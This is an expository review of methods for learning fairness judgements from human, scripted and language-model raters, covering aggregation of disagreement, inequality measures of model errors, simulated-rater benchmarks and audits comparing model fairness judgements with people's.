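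How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. The table shows how much training reduced toxicity under five treatments of the same ratings.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | −0.039 |

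The treatments also left different amounts of training data. Keeping every rating gave the models 5,475 ratings, while requiring unanimity left only about 260 pairs. But the amount of data cannot fully explain the differences in performance, because averaging leaves one label per pair and did almost as well as keeping every rating. An average also reflects a strong minority rating that a majority vote would discard.

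Finer rating scales also helped. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two, though the two-point version also dropped all neutral ratings. A developer collecting fairness labels could similarly ask raters how much fairer one option is than another. The training algorithm mattered more than the scale. When the researchers trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together, one algorithm reduced toxicity by 0.159 and another by 0.020.

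These results measure reductions in a model's toxicity, as judged by another language model that agreed with human experts 85% of the time. A model can become less toxic without representing its raters any better. Fairness labels also have no comparable score that everyone wants to lower, so a developer could not use the same test to choose between the treatments.

Demographic groups capture people's views only crudely. Two women, or two conservatives, often rated the toxicity of the same response differently. Agreement within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. A developer who balances the groups still has to decide how to handle disagreement within each one.

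### Whether experts agree

Specialists might agree more because they know the subject. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. After a 90-minute session to practise using the scales, three certified psychiatrists each scored the same 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages on eight qualities, from empathy to potential harm.

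Agreement was poor on all eight. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually treat values below 0.40 as poor. Raters disagreed most on responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least on those about ADHD.

Interviews helped explain the differences. One psychiatrist looked first for anything that could hurt the user, another asked whether the response would encourage the user to seek help, and the third paid most attention to cultural context. They differed most on whether a chatbot made its limits clear. The third psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, while the first accepted a suggestion to seek professional help. Of 170 responses that the first psychiatrist scored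 4 on this quality, the third scored 163 at 2, so averaging their scores would give those 163 responses a 3, which neither psychiatrist gave them.

Part of this disagreement would have disappeared if the psychiatrists had compared responses instead of scoring them. A rater who always gives two points less than a colleague ranks the responses the same way, but the difference in strictness lowers the correlation. The harm scores are also hard to interpret, because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale but elsewhere treats a higher harm score as worse. Nobody rated a response twice, so some of the disagreement may come from psychiatrists who would have scored the same response differently the second time.

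Even so, the interviews suggest that more expertise would not remove all the disagreement. In kidney allocation, for instance, specialists could agree on how long each patient would probably live after a transplant and still disagree about whether the younger patient should come first.

### One set of views, different winners

Different rules for combining the same labels can produce different outcomes. For example, suppose 100 raters compare three divisions between two people: (4, 4), (7, 3) and (8, 1). Sixty raters judge by the worse-off person, so they rank (4, 4) first, (7, 3) second and (8, 1) last. The other 40 judge by the total, so they rank (7, 3) first, (8, 1) second and (4, 4) last.

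| Way of combining | What it assumes | Whom it favours | Choice here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all comparisons | Labels are noisy signs of one shared view | People content with a compromise, and groups that supply more labels | (7, 3) |
| Majority vote on each question | The minority's answers are errors | The majority | (4, 4) |
| Average numerical ratings | Everyone uses the scale in the same way | Raters who use the ends of the scale | Depends on the ratings |
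| Give each group's model equal weight | The developer has chosen the right groups | Members of small groups | (7, 3) |
| Predict the spread of answers | The model can predict individuals | Nobody, until someone uses the prediction to decide | None |
| Nash learning | Only head-to-head results matter | The majority, if one option beats every other | (4, 4) |
| Protect the worst-served group | Satisfaction is comparable across groups | The group that is hardest to please | (7, 3) |

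Pooling ranks (7, 3) first, although 60% of raters prefer (4, 4). Halpern and colleagues explain this with a theorem: given enough data and a separate score for each option, a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their Borda scores, meaning their average win rates against the other options. This happens because, at the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one. Here (7, 3) beats (8, 1) every time and (4, 4) 40% of the time, so it averages 70%, while (4, 4) averages 60%. The fitted model predicts that 58% of raters would choose (7, 3) over (4, 4), but 40% do.

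Such rules can reject an option that beats every other one head to head, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts as a known fault. But (7, 3) is everyone's first or second choice, and (4, 4) is the last choice of 40 people, so someone who values broad acceptance could reasonably prefer the pooled result. Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism of Borda's rule, that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones.

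The effect of (8, 1), which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. If the developer leaves it out, (4, 4) beats (7, 3) by 60 to 40 under pooling too. Adding near-copies of an option can have a similar effect, so a developer who writes many questions about very unequal divisions may change how the model ranks the more equal ones. Taking a majority vote on each question first avoids the problem in this example, but it treats a 51 to 49 result like a unanimous one.

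Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists incentives for strategic answers among the problems with pooled labels. In the example, the 60 raters could falsely say that (8, 1) is fairer than (7, 3). The win rate of (7, 3) would fall to 40%, and (4, 4) would win. Anonymous crowdworkers have little reason to do this, but the stakeholders who helped design the food donation system had an interest in the result.

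Group weights depend heavily on how the developer divides the raters. With two groups, each counting for half, (7, 3) has a win rate of 75% and (4, 4) has one of 50%. If the developer splits the group of 60 raters in two by age, those raters' view gets two thirds of the weight and the two options tie at 67%. A rule that protects the worst-served group is even more sensitive to the choice of groups, because a very small group can block an option that everyone else wants, whether it objects out of a neglected need or a prejudice.

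Training a model to predict the spread of raters' answers avoids having to choose one answer as correct. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a model that predicts each rater's answer by sending the text through different sub-networks depending on the rater's demographic traits. It outperformed every model it was compared with, for every group, on a large set of toxicity ratings where groups differed clearly. On ratings of chatbot safety, where demographic traits predicted little, a general language model did better.

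A simpler method keeps one score for each option but adjusts the gap between scores to the level of agreement. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, subtract a margin from the score gap in the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) - m\big), \qquad m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

Here A is the chosen option, σ is the logistic curve, and k out of n judges prefer A. With ten judges, m is 0.2 when they split 6 to 4 and 1 when they all agree, so training separates the scores more when the judges agree. The researchers used a language model as the judges. On 106 questions with more than one good answer, the correlation with people's estimates of how others would choose rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The minority still has no score of its own. Padmakumar and colleagues also question whether developers should combine conflicting preferences at all.

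### Measuring whom the model serves badly

A developer can check how unequally a model's errors fall on different raters. Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues (2024), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, adapt measures of income inequality for this purpose, including the Gini coefficient:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{u,v} |E_u - E_v|}{2n^2 \bar{E}}$$

E<sub>u</sub> is the model's error rate for rater u, n is the number of raters and Ē is the average error rate. A model that always predicts the equal split is wrong 40% of the time in both cases at the start of this section, but G differs between them. When 60 raters firmly support the equal split and 40 firmly oppose it, the model is never wrong about the first group and always wrong about the second, so G is 0.6. When all 100 raters lean 60 to 40, the model has the same error rate for everyone, so G is 0.

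To calculate it, the developer needs to know who gave each label. Gowaikar and colleagues point out that several widely used preference datasets, including "Helpful and Harmless" and WebGPT, do not record this.

They also propose the largest error for any rater, the gap between the best-served and worst-served raters, and the Kuznets ratio, which here divides the errors of the worst-served fifth by those of the best-served fifth. Another proposed measure is the Atkinson index, whose parameter ε is meant to give more weight to the poorest people in a society. Applied to error rates, it instead gives more weight to the raters the model serves best, because their error rates are lowest. When ε is at its highest setting, the index compares only the best-served rater with the average. Applying the index to accuracy instead of error would fix this.

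Using accuracy instead of error also changes the Gini coefficient. For two raters with error rates of 10% and 30%, the coefficient is 0.25 when calculated from errors and 0.06 when calculated from accuracies.

In Gowaikar and colleagues' experiment, 1,000 people each rated 100 jokes. The Kuznets ratio was 4.8 with ordinary scaling of the ratings and 2.8 with a method designed to preserve unanimous preferences. But under the second method, the average squared error rose from about 0.27 to 0.89, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served people nearly tripled. Some of the increase may come from the change of scale. Still, a ratio can improve while the model gets worse for everyone, so the developer should also check the average and largest errors.

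Giving a model information about each user does not guarantee equal accuracy either. On one benchmark, Zhao and colleagues found that a personalised reward model correctly predicted 89% of the majority's choices and 34% of minorities' choices. On the other, giving minority users more weight helped them almost as much as Zhao and colleagues' own method, but it lowered accuracy for the majority by more than 2 percentage points. Their method avoids nearly all of that loss by training a specialist model for each group, then a single model to imitate the specialists' scores.

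A developer can also keep the group models separate. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical responses. Replacing the pooled model with separate ones raised accuracy from 47% to 68% and cut the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 16 to 10 percentage points. The paper attributes the pooled model's failure to a dominant majority, but each group had 20 raters, so the experiment does not test what happens when one group outnumbers another. The pooled model's 47% accuracy is also below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that something besides averaging went wrong.

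Separate models for different raters suit questions of style, because one user can get a short answer and another a long one. But when raters disagree about which patient should get the only available kidney, the developer still has to choose whose judgement to follow, even if a model predicts every rater's answer perfectly.

### Resolving, representing or deciding

Halpern and colleagues observe that ordinary reward modelling treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting answers as noisy observations of one truth. Pooling more labels is a sensible way to find the correct answers to fairness questions if such answers exist and raters make independent errors. But if raters disagree because they hold different values, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the share who hold each view.

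Discussion can resolve some disagreements, and Ilvento recommends it for people who judge similarity differently. It is most promising when raters have misread a chart or disagree about a fact. Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would have helped the psychiatrists in their study, since agreement would have required at least one of them to give up a defensible approach to treatment. They add that long discussion may produce conformity instead of better judgement. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test it by bringing the psychiatrists together after the ratings.

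Other researchers want the system to represent disagreement. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three responses to questions where cultural or religious background might matter. Three people judged the responses to each of the 107 questions. For 79% of the questions, at least two responses had majority approval, so a method that kept only the top response would have discarded at least one other that most raters accepted.

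The 79% figure is weaker evidence of shared views than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The question format is useful, though. In the example with three divisions, 60 raters might accept (4, 4) and (7, 3), while the other 40 accept (7, 3) and (8, 1). A developer would then know that all the raters accept (7, 3), which their first choices would not show.

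When no option is acceptable to everyone, a fair procedure may give those who lose out a reason to accept the result. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) uses simulations to compare policies designed to give every party a fair say with policies that aim only for high total benefit or equal outcomes. The procedurally fair policies also did well on benefit and equality. The outcome-focused policies generally became less procedurally fair as disagreement grew, except for the one that minimised inequality.

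The food donation project used such a procedure with real people, who also had a say in how many votes each group should get. This makes the value judgement about each group's influence visible, although someone still had to decide who could take part. In a pooled reward model, each group's influence depends on how many labels it supplied.

An open and inclusive procedure can still produce an unjust rule, for instance if most raters share a prejudice against the group the rule would disadvantage. A developer who relies on votes therefore needs some limits that the votes cannot change, such as a ban on counting race against a loan applicant. These limits have to come from a source other than the raters' labels, because they are meant to overrule those labels.

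## Labels from scripted simulated raters

Repeating questions, recruiting raters from every group and deciding how much each view should count take time and money. Many researchers avoid this work by using a scripted rater, a program that calculates each option's score from a formula and labels the higher-scoring option as preferred. With Gini weights of 1 and ½, it scores (4, 4) at 6 and (9, 1) at 5.5, so it always labels (4, 4) as fairer. It needs no data about people, unlike the virtual players in the investment game.

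Scripted raters are common throughout preference learning. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review reporting that researchers tested fewer than half of the algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 on people other than themselves.

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for a common test in which a simulated two-legged robot has to walk. At each step, the formula multiplies a posture term, which is highest when the robot stands tall and upright, by a speed term, which rises until the robot reaches 1 metre per second and then stays level. A robot with perfect posture scores 0.17 when standing still, 0.58 at half a metre per second and 1 at full speed. The scripted rater adds up the scores in each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. A run therefore scores the same as a walk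 at 1 metre per second with equally good posture.

### Adding errors to the script

A rater that never makes a mistake is unrealistic, so researchers often add errors. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark by Kimin Lee and colleagues, provides a widely used recipe. A version for fairness labels would be

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}, \qquad R(A) = G_w\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{k} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, \mathbf r(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

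where **r** is the true list of benefits at each step. A low β makes the choices more random. A γ below 1 makes the rater short-sighted, because the early steps of a clip count for less than the last ones. The program can also flip a fixed share of the finished labels.

In 2026, Siddique and colleagues tested FPbRL, the method that learns a separate reward for each person, with simulated teachers that had three kinds of flaw: short-sightedness, deviations and perturbed feedback. They report that the learned policies still balanced efficiency and equity.

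Short-sightedness matters especially for fairness because it can make taking turns look unequal. Suppose that in one clip the first person gets 4 units on Monday and the second person gets 4 units on Tuesday, while in another each person gets nothing on Monday and 3 units on Tuesday. The totals are (4, 4) and (3, 3), so the first clip is better for both people. But if γ is 0.5, Monday's 4 units count as only 2, so the rater scores the clips at 4 and 4.5 and picks the second.

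Even a modest share of flipped labels can make training fail. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot arm had to press a button. A policy trained directly on the task's reward formula always succeeded. A standard preference-learning method succeeded 16% of the time when 10% of its labels were flipped, and 2% when 15% were flipped. Starting from a rough handwritten guess at the reward, and using labels only to correct it, raised these success rates to 99% and 46%.

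These figures may overstate the damage from human inconsistency. In the kidney studies, people changed their answers mainly on divisive pairs, whereas a program that flips labels at random gets obvious pairs wrong just as often as close ones.

None of these errors represents disagreement about what is fair. Suppose a survey has 1,000 questions, and in 100 of them the more equal option has the lower total. A human rater who cares only about totals might contradict the Gini formula on those 100 questions and agree with it on the rest. A scripted rater with a 10% error rate would also contradict it about 100 times, but its errors would be spread across all kinds of question and partly cancel out. The human rater's contradictions would all follow a different rule, favouring the higher total, so an algorithm that copes well with the scripted rater could still infer the wrong preferences from the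 human one.

### One formula for the labels and the grade

Siddique and colleagues use the same Gini function to train and evaluate the policy and to determine the scripted rater's labels. If they repeated the experiments with weights of 1 and 0.9, the scripted rater would label (9, 1) as fairer than (4, 4), because the function would score them 9.1 and 7.6. The policy would learn to choose (9, 1) and would score highly in the evaluation. The experiment can succeed with these weights or the original ones, so its success is not evidence that people share the view of fairness behind either set.

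The test still has some value, because the algorithm could fail it. The labels show only which clip the rater preferred, so the network has to infer how much each person received, and the policy has to find behaviour that raises the score. Success shows that the algorithm can recover and optimise a function of this kind when the rater uses it. Siddique and colleagues describe their approach as readily applicable with humans in the loop. The software could take human labels without changes, but the experiments do not show how well it would serve people who weigh equality differently from the scripted rater.

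A researcher can test part of this without hiring anyone by giving the scripted rater different weights from those built into the reward model, such as 1 and 0.9 instead of 1 and ½. Grading the policy by the rater's weights would then show how much the mismatch lowers its score.

### Fifty people per pair

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues made the fullest direct comparison between a scripted rater and people. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. For each task, one policy learned from an error-free scripted rater's labels and another from the labels of a crowd that had read a description of the task. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority's answer became the label. The 2,033 people who took part gave about 280,000 answers. At a minute each, that many fairness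 judgements would take more than 4,600 hours.

Each policy trained for 500,000 steps. New labels arrived in ten rounds, the last at step 190,000. The table shows average performance, scaled so that 1 matches a policy trained directly on the task's formula.

| Part of training | Labels from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last round of labels | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
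| | Scripted rater | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Scripted rater | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Whole run | People | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| | Scripted rater | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The two kinds of label worked about equally well until the last round, and nearly all of the gap opened afterwards. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people are less able to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the target. This fits the walking task, where the crowd's labels matched the formula less often in the last two rounds. It fits the standing task less well, because the gap was largest there even though the match with the formula rose slightly towards the end. Across the tasks, people also agreed with each other more as training went on, and may have been agreeing on something the formula does not measure.

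The evaluation favours the scripted rater because both policies are scored with the formula that produced its labels. If people wanted the robot to do something the formula does not reward, a policy that did it would score lower. A high score does not prove success either. Metcalf and colleagues show the crowd-trained policy's movement as an example of walking, but the robot is running, with both feet off the ground.

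The first round gives the cleanest comparison, because after it the policies behaved differently and the crowd and the scripted rater were no longer judging the same clips. After 20,000 steps of training on first-round labels, the policies trained on human labels did better than those trained on scripted labels, scoring 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking and 1.01 against 0.96 for running.

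Metcalf and colleagues attribute the advantage to ties. Early in training the robot mostly flails, and people often called two clips equally bad. The scripted rater never did, because it treats any difference between two totals as a preference, and totals are almost never exactly equal. The reward model then learns to separate clips that hardly differ. A scripted fairness rater has the same defect unless the researcher sets a margin within which two options count as equally fair.

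The crowd's majority matched the scripted label on 71% of first-round pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The mismatches include ties and pairs where people preferred the lower-scoring clip. Running had the lowest match but the smallest difference in performance, so close agreement was evidently not necessary for similar results.

Metcalf and colleagues also trained policies on only the 100 first-round pairs that people agreed on most. The walking score was 0.56, compared with 0.87 for 100 random pairs. The standing score was also lower, and the running score was slightly higher. A developer who discards contested fairness questions may likewise lose useful labels, though training on the pairs with the least agreement gave the worst results on all three tasks.

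### Smaller comparisons

Human labels should be noisier when one person judges each pair than when the majority of 50 people decides. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies from ten labelled pairs, which their software extended to thousands of similar clips. Across seven robot datasets, the average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. Most of the difference came from two datasets with a walking robot, including one where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Human labels gave slightly better results on a hopping task.

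Luu and colleagues used human labels in their main tests on another hopping dataset because scripted labels remained ineffective even in large numbers. A policy trained directly on the formula behind the scripted labels did well on that dataset, so a formula can be a good reward and still produce poor labels.

Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people, nearly all with a background in computing, to rate single clips instead of comparing pairs. Raters could choose their own scale, and used between 4 and 12 levels. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores, whereas a scripted rater would have rated those clips alike. Even so, policies trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings. The instructions probably helped by explaining which behaviour was better. For the hopping robot, for example, the best behaviour was several hops in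 a row without falling.

Cao and colleagues had five volunteers compare clips of a robot arm opening a window, and found that their method needed fewer human labels than a standard one. But the screen showed each clip's score as a "soft reference". In the vehicle game described earlier, displaying a score moved people's labels towards it, so these volunteers' answers are not independent of the formula behind the scores.

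The vehicle game is also the clearest case of people favouring lower-scoring behaviour. Uncoached raters tended to judge the quality of the vehicle's decisions, which the total score doesn't measure, so those who chose a clip with a lower total were not necessarily making mistakes.

### What carries over to fairness

These studies support using scripted raters for some engineering questions, such as whether an algorithm can learn from a few hundred labels or whether it fails when a tenth of them are wrong. Metcalf and colleagues think conclusions from scripted labels are likely to hold for human ones until the final round of feedback. An algorithm for learning fair policies has to solve the same technical problems, and researchers have little reason to spend people's time on versions that fail even with perfect labels.

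The way these studies measure success does not work for fairness judgements, because fairness has no agreed true score. In the walking task, researchers can count departures from the formula as errors because they wrote the formula to describe walking and told the raters what to look for. If people's fairness judgements repeatedly depart from a welfare function, the developer may have chosen the wrong function.

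Suppose raters who care about totals train a policy that always chooses (9, 1) over (4, 4). The policy does what they want, but Gini weights of 1 and ½ give it 5.5 out of a possible 6, or 0.92 on the scale that Metcalf and colleagues use. A researcher might attribute the missing 0.08 to noisy labels and look for a better algorithm. Only the raters' judgement of the policy's behaviour could reveal the mistake.

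### Planting preferences to test a questionnaire

Simulation is more useful for checking whether a model can recover known preferences. The researcher invents people whose preferences follow a set formula, generates their answers to the questionnaire and compares what the model learns with the formula. Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method for learning p this way.

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) used scripted simulated raters on a large scale for a questionnaire about humanitarian aid. Participants in the real study will face 27 dilemmas about whom to help when there is not enough for everyone. The model represents each choice by seven ethical criteria and learns eight sets of weights, which it mixes according to the participant's background and behaviour. Nowak explains that a planted population is needed because "on real preference data there is no answer key".

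The test ran in four steps:

1. Nowak fixed the hidden preferences before training. The simulated population had eight moral types spread over five regions, along with deliberate biases such as favouring one's own group.
2. The simulated people answered through the same software that real participants will use. Each scored the options by a weighted sum of the criteria, with random noise, and could also refuse, skip or split the money where the scenario allowed it.
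3. The model trained on about 93 million of their choices without access to the answer key.
4. A separate program compared what the model had learned with the planted values.

The model ranked the seven criteria correctly by importance. It recovered the eight hidden types fairly well, scoring 0.67 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. All 16 planned checks passed, though Nowak acknowledges that two were weaker than their titles suggest. Some checks tested whether the model could detect the planted biases, a useful step before claiming to have removed them.

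Real participants will be harder to model. The simulated people weigh and add the criteria much as the model does, whereas half of the people interviewed about kidney patients used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot express. There will also be far less data. Nowak cites a rule of thumb that a neural choice model needs at least 50 observations per network weight. The small network that corrects the model's weighted sums has 2,353 weights, so it would need about 118,000 answers. The real study is expected to collect several thousand per group of participants. At that scale, Nowak plans to compare the model with a statistical method better suited to small samples. By November 2026, only 12 people had answered the questionnaire, giving 206 test responses, and Nowak had not trained any model on real data.

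The project also shows that a recovery test can miss flaws in the scoring formula. Its planner, which allocates an aid budget, achieved 99.4% of an ideal planner's score. But the formula gives the same credit for closing a household's relative shortfall whether two people live there or eight, although helping eight costs roughly three times as much. This puts people in large households at a disadvantage. Nowak found this problem, which even a perfect score would not have revealed, by examining the formula.

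A recovery test can reveal useless questions in a fairness survey before anyone pays for answers. Suppose a developer simulates two raters who compare allocations by their power means, one with p = 0 and the other with p = −1. Both choose (4, 4) over (9, 1), so that question cannot distinguish them however often it is asked. Replacing (4, 4) with (2, 2) does distinguish them. The power mean of (9, 1) is 3 at p = 0 and 1.8 at p = −1, so only the second rater chooses (2, 2). The simulated raters should answer only as many questions as real raters will, and make errors at the rates found in people.

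The developer should also include simulated raters whom the model cannot represent. For example, a rater might insist that nobody gets less than 2 units and otherwise prefer the larger total. This rater chooses (4, 4) over (100, 1), but (9, 2) over (4, 4). No equally weighted power mean fits both choices, because the first requires p to be below about −0.39 and the second requires it to be above about −0.21. If the software reports a value of p for this rater without flagging a poor fit, it could do the same for a real person who follows that rule.

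## Language models as substitute raters

A scripted rater needs a number for every benefit and a formula to combine them, but a language model can label options described in ordinary words. The developer's software gives the model a prompt that describes both options and the goal, then asks which option meets the goal better. The reward model trains on the reply as it would on a person's preference label. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

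Developers use language models as raters because they are fast and cheap. The models have also been trained on a vast amount of human writing about who deserves what, so their answers might reflect common views of fairness that nobody has put into a formula. If a developer already knows what trade-off the system should make and only needs something to apply it, low cost is reason enough to use a model. But a developer who wants to learn what people think is fair also needs the model's answers to resemble people's.

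### Traffic lights trained on written instructions

Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, trained a policy to run the lights at a simulated four-way junction. People took part only before training began, when they wrote down the objectives and an overall goal, such as cutting emissions while losing little or no throughput (the number of vehicles that get through). Software then turned the simulator's readings into sentences about the lights, the traffic in each lane and the carbon emitted. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, labelled pairs of short traffic scenes in three steps:

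1. It assessed each scene separately, on every objective and on the overall goal.
2. It compared the two scenes.
3. It answered 1 or 2 for the better scene, or 0 if it was unsure or found no difference.

The software discarded the 0 answers, which made up 44% of the total and included any genuine ties as well as the unsure answers.

Each training run used about 20,000 labels, which reportedly cost 10 to 20 cents in total. The reported total of one to two million tokens (fragments of words) allows only 50 to 100 per label. That seems too few for two descriptions of a junction, so the true cost may be several times higher, though still very small. People would need more than 330 hours to produce 20,000 labels at a minute each.

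The resulting policy beat policies trained on throughput alone or emissions alone. It did slightly worse than a policy trained on a weighted sum of the two, emitting about 65 grams of carbon per second compared with 60, with similar throughput. But the researchers had to try nine different weights to find the best sum.

In another test, traffic was equally heavy from all sides and only the instructions changed. With instructions to balance the two directions, their throughput was almost equal. The north-south share rose to 58% with instructions to give that direction priority because of buses, and to 77% with instructions to give it high throughput because of possible emergency vehicles.

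A developer can therefore steer the policy with words. But nobody specified the 58% figure, and Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic did not check the language model's labels against human ones. How long other drivers should wait for a bus is a fairness judgement, and here it came from the model's interpretation of "prioritise". FPbRL's weights of 1 and ½ may also be wrong, but anyone can read them and dispute them.

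### Labelling the steps of an argument

Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, used a language model to label reasoning instead of outcomes. They call a reasoning step fair if it does not rely on stereotypes about a group. They had four language models answer about 4,400 questions from a bias test, many of which give too little information for a definite answer. GPT-4o mini then labeled each of the 255,000 steps in the models' reasoning as biased or unbiased, and the researchers trained a smaller model to predict those labels.

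This smaller model, the Fairness Reward Model, helps another language model make decisions. The other model reasons through a case 32 times, and the reward model scores every step from 0 to 1. Each line of reasoning then gets a vote with weight proportional to

$$e^{\,r/\tau}$$

where r is the average score of its steps and τ sets how much fairness counts. In one case about a defendant's risk of reoffending, a line of reasoning that treated race as irrelevant scored 0.93, and one that cited race as a risk factor scored 0.70. At τ = 0.2, the setting in most of the experiments, the first gets about three times the weight of the second.

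The method narrowed gaps in error rates between groups on three tasks it had not trained on: predicting reoffending, moderating comments and identifying people's occupations from their biographies. In the main tests it did so without a significant loss of accuracy. This is better evidence than a scripted rater usually provides, because the researchers measured the gaps using recorded outcomes rather than the labels that trained the model.

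The labels themselves matched human judgement less well. Three of the paper's authors each labelled 100 steps. GPT-4o mini agreed with them 75% of the time on average, and they agreed with one another 88% of the time. Hall and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but GPT-4o mini labelled 79% of the full set unbiased, and two labellers who each gave that label to a random 79% of steps would agree 67% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.23 between GPT-4o mini and the authors and 0.61 among the authors.

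GPT-4o mini's errors also followed a pattern. It sometimes marked a step as biased just for naming a group, even when the step only repeated facts from the question, and it missed implied bias. The reward model seems to have learned the first error. In one case, it gave a score of about 0.74 both to a line of reasoning that mentioned a racial stereotype but decided on other grounds and to one that used the stereotype in its conclusion. Labels can evidently reduce a measurable gap even when they are a poor record of what people consider biased.

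### The same questions as 150 people

Han and colleagues used the pirate study to compare language models with people directly. Their audit, *Fair Like Us?*, tested seven models, the newest of which was GPT-5.6-Terra. Each model stood in for all 150 participants, answering the same ten questions as each participant in the same order, with its earlier answers kept in its context. This produced 1,500 answers per model.

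The table shows, as percentages, how often each model gave the same answer as the person it stood in for and how often it judged bundles acceptable. For questions that offered a swap, keeping the bundle counts as acceptance.

| Respondent | Matched the person | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | PROP1 | EF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 81 | 66 | 46 | 48 | 39 |
| Phi-4-14B | 67 | 97 | 64 | 19 | 21 | 22 |
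| DeepSeek-70B | 63 | 82 | 58 | 42 | 42 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 94 | 55 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 61 | 100 | 47 | under 1 | under 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 96 | 48 | under 1 | under 1 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56 | 74 | 41 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55 | 94 | 53 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

People and models both favoured envy-free divisions most, then proportional ones, with the three relaxed standards well behind. Five of the seven models accepted at least 94% of envy-free shares, and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted every one. Most of the models were much stricter than people. People accepted shares that met only a relaxed standard 39% to 48% of the time, while GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. More capable models were no closer to people's judgements, and Phi-4-14B, one of the smallest, matched those judgements most often.

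An overly strict fairness rater is a problem when the exact standards cannot be met and the system has to choose among imperfect divisions. If the rater labels nearly all of them "unacceptable", a reward model learns little about which is best. Han and colleagues add that a strict model negotiating for somebody could block a deal that the person would have accepted.

The models also traded differently from people when they could see what each bundle was worth to every pirate. They took 80% to 85% of the swaps that would benefit both sides, compared with 48% for people. Three models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, took more than 99% of the swaps that would benefit only themselves, compared with 72% for people. People gave up value to benefit another pirate in 17% of the cases where they could, while six models never did and Gemma-3-27B did in 2%.

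Han and colleagues interpret the human self-sacrifice as concern for others. Some people may instead have confused two columns of numbers and swapped for a worse bundle by mistake. The percentages appear to be based on only about 40 cases, so a few such mistakes would change them noticeably. It is also unclear what self-interest means for a model that receives no treasure. A developer would normally want judgements from an outside spectator, which the audit did not test.

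### How much agreement is possible

The models scored 55% to 67%, but no model could reach 100%, because different people answered the same question differently. If three of four people accept a bundle, a model that always gives the same answer can match at most 75% of them. Han and colleagues therefore compare the models with a baseline that always gives the most common human answer to each question.

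That baseline is generous because the most common answer to each question is chosen after people have answered. The 1,500 human answers cover 372 questions, about four answers each. If four people answered a question by tossing coins, the most common answer would still match 69% of their answers on average. A developer could instead compare a substitute's accuracy with how often two people give the same answer. If 75% of people accept a bundle, two people chosen at random will agree about it 62.5% of the time, so a model that matches people 61% of the time on such a question does about as well as another person would.

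High agreement with people also does not guarantee that a model's labels are useful. Most people called their share acceptable, and most took a swap when they could. A program that labelled every share acceptable and took every swap would match about 71% of the human answers, if any two swaps count as a match. That is more than any of the seven models achieved, but the program's labels would be useless because they would not depend on the division.

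The models matched people best when a bundle was very small or very large, which is also when people agreed with each other. *Who Gets the Kidney?* shows the same pattern for choices between patients. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine models questions from earlier kidney surveys, including some that Boerstler and colleagues had repeated to test whether people's answers were stable. The models nearly always chose the patient whom almost everyone favoured, but in several of the pairs that divided people, most models chose the patient whom the majority had rejected.

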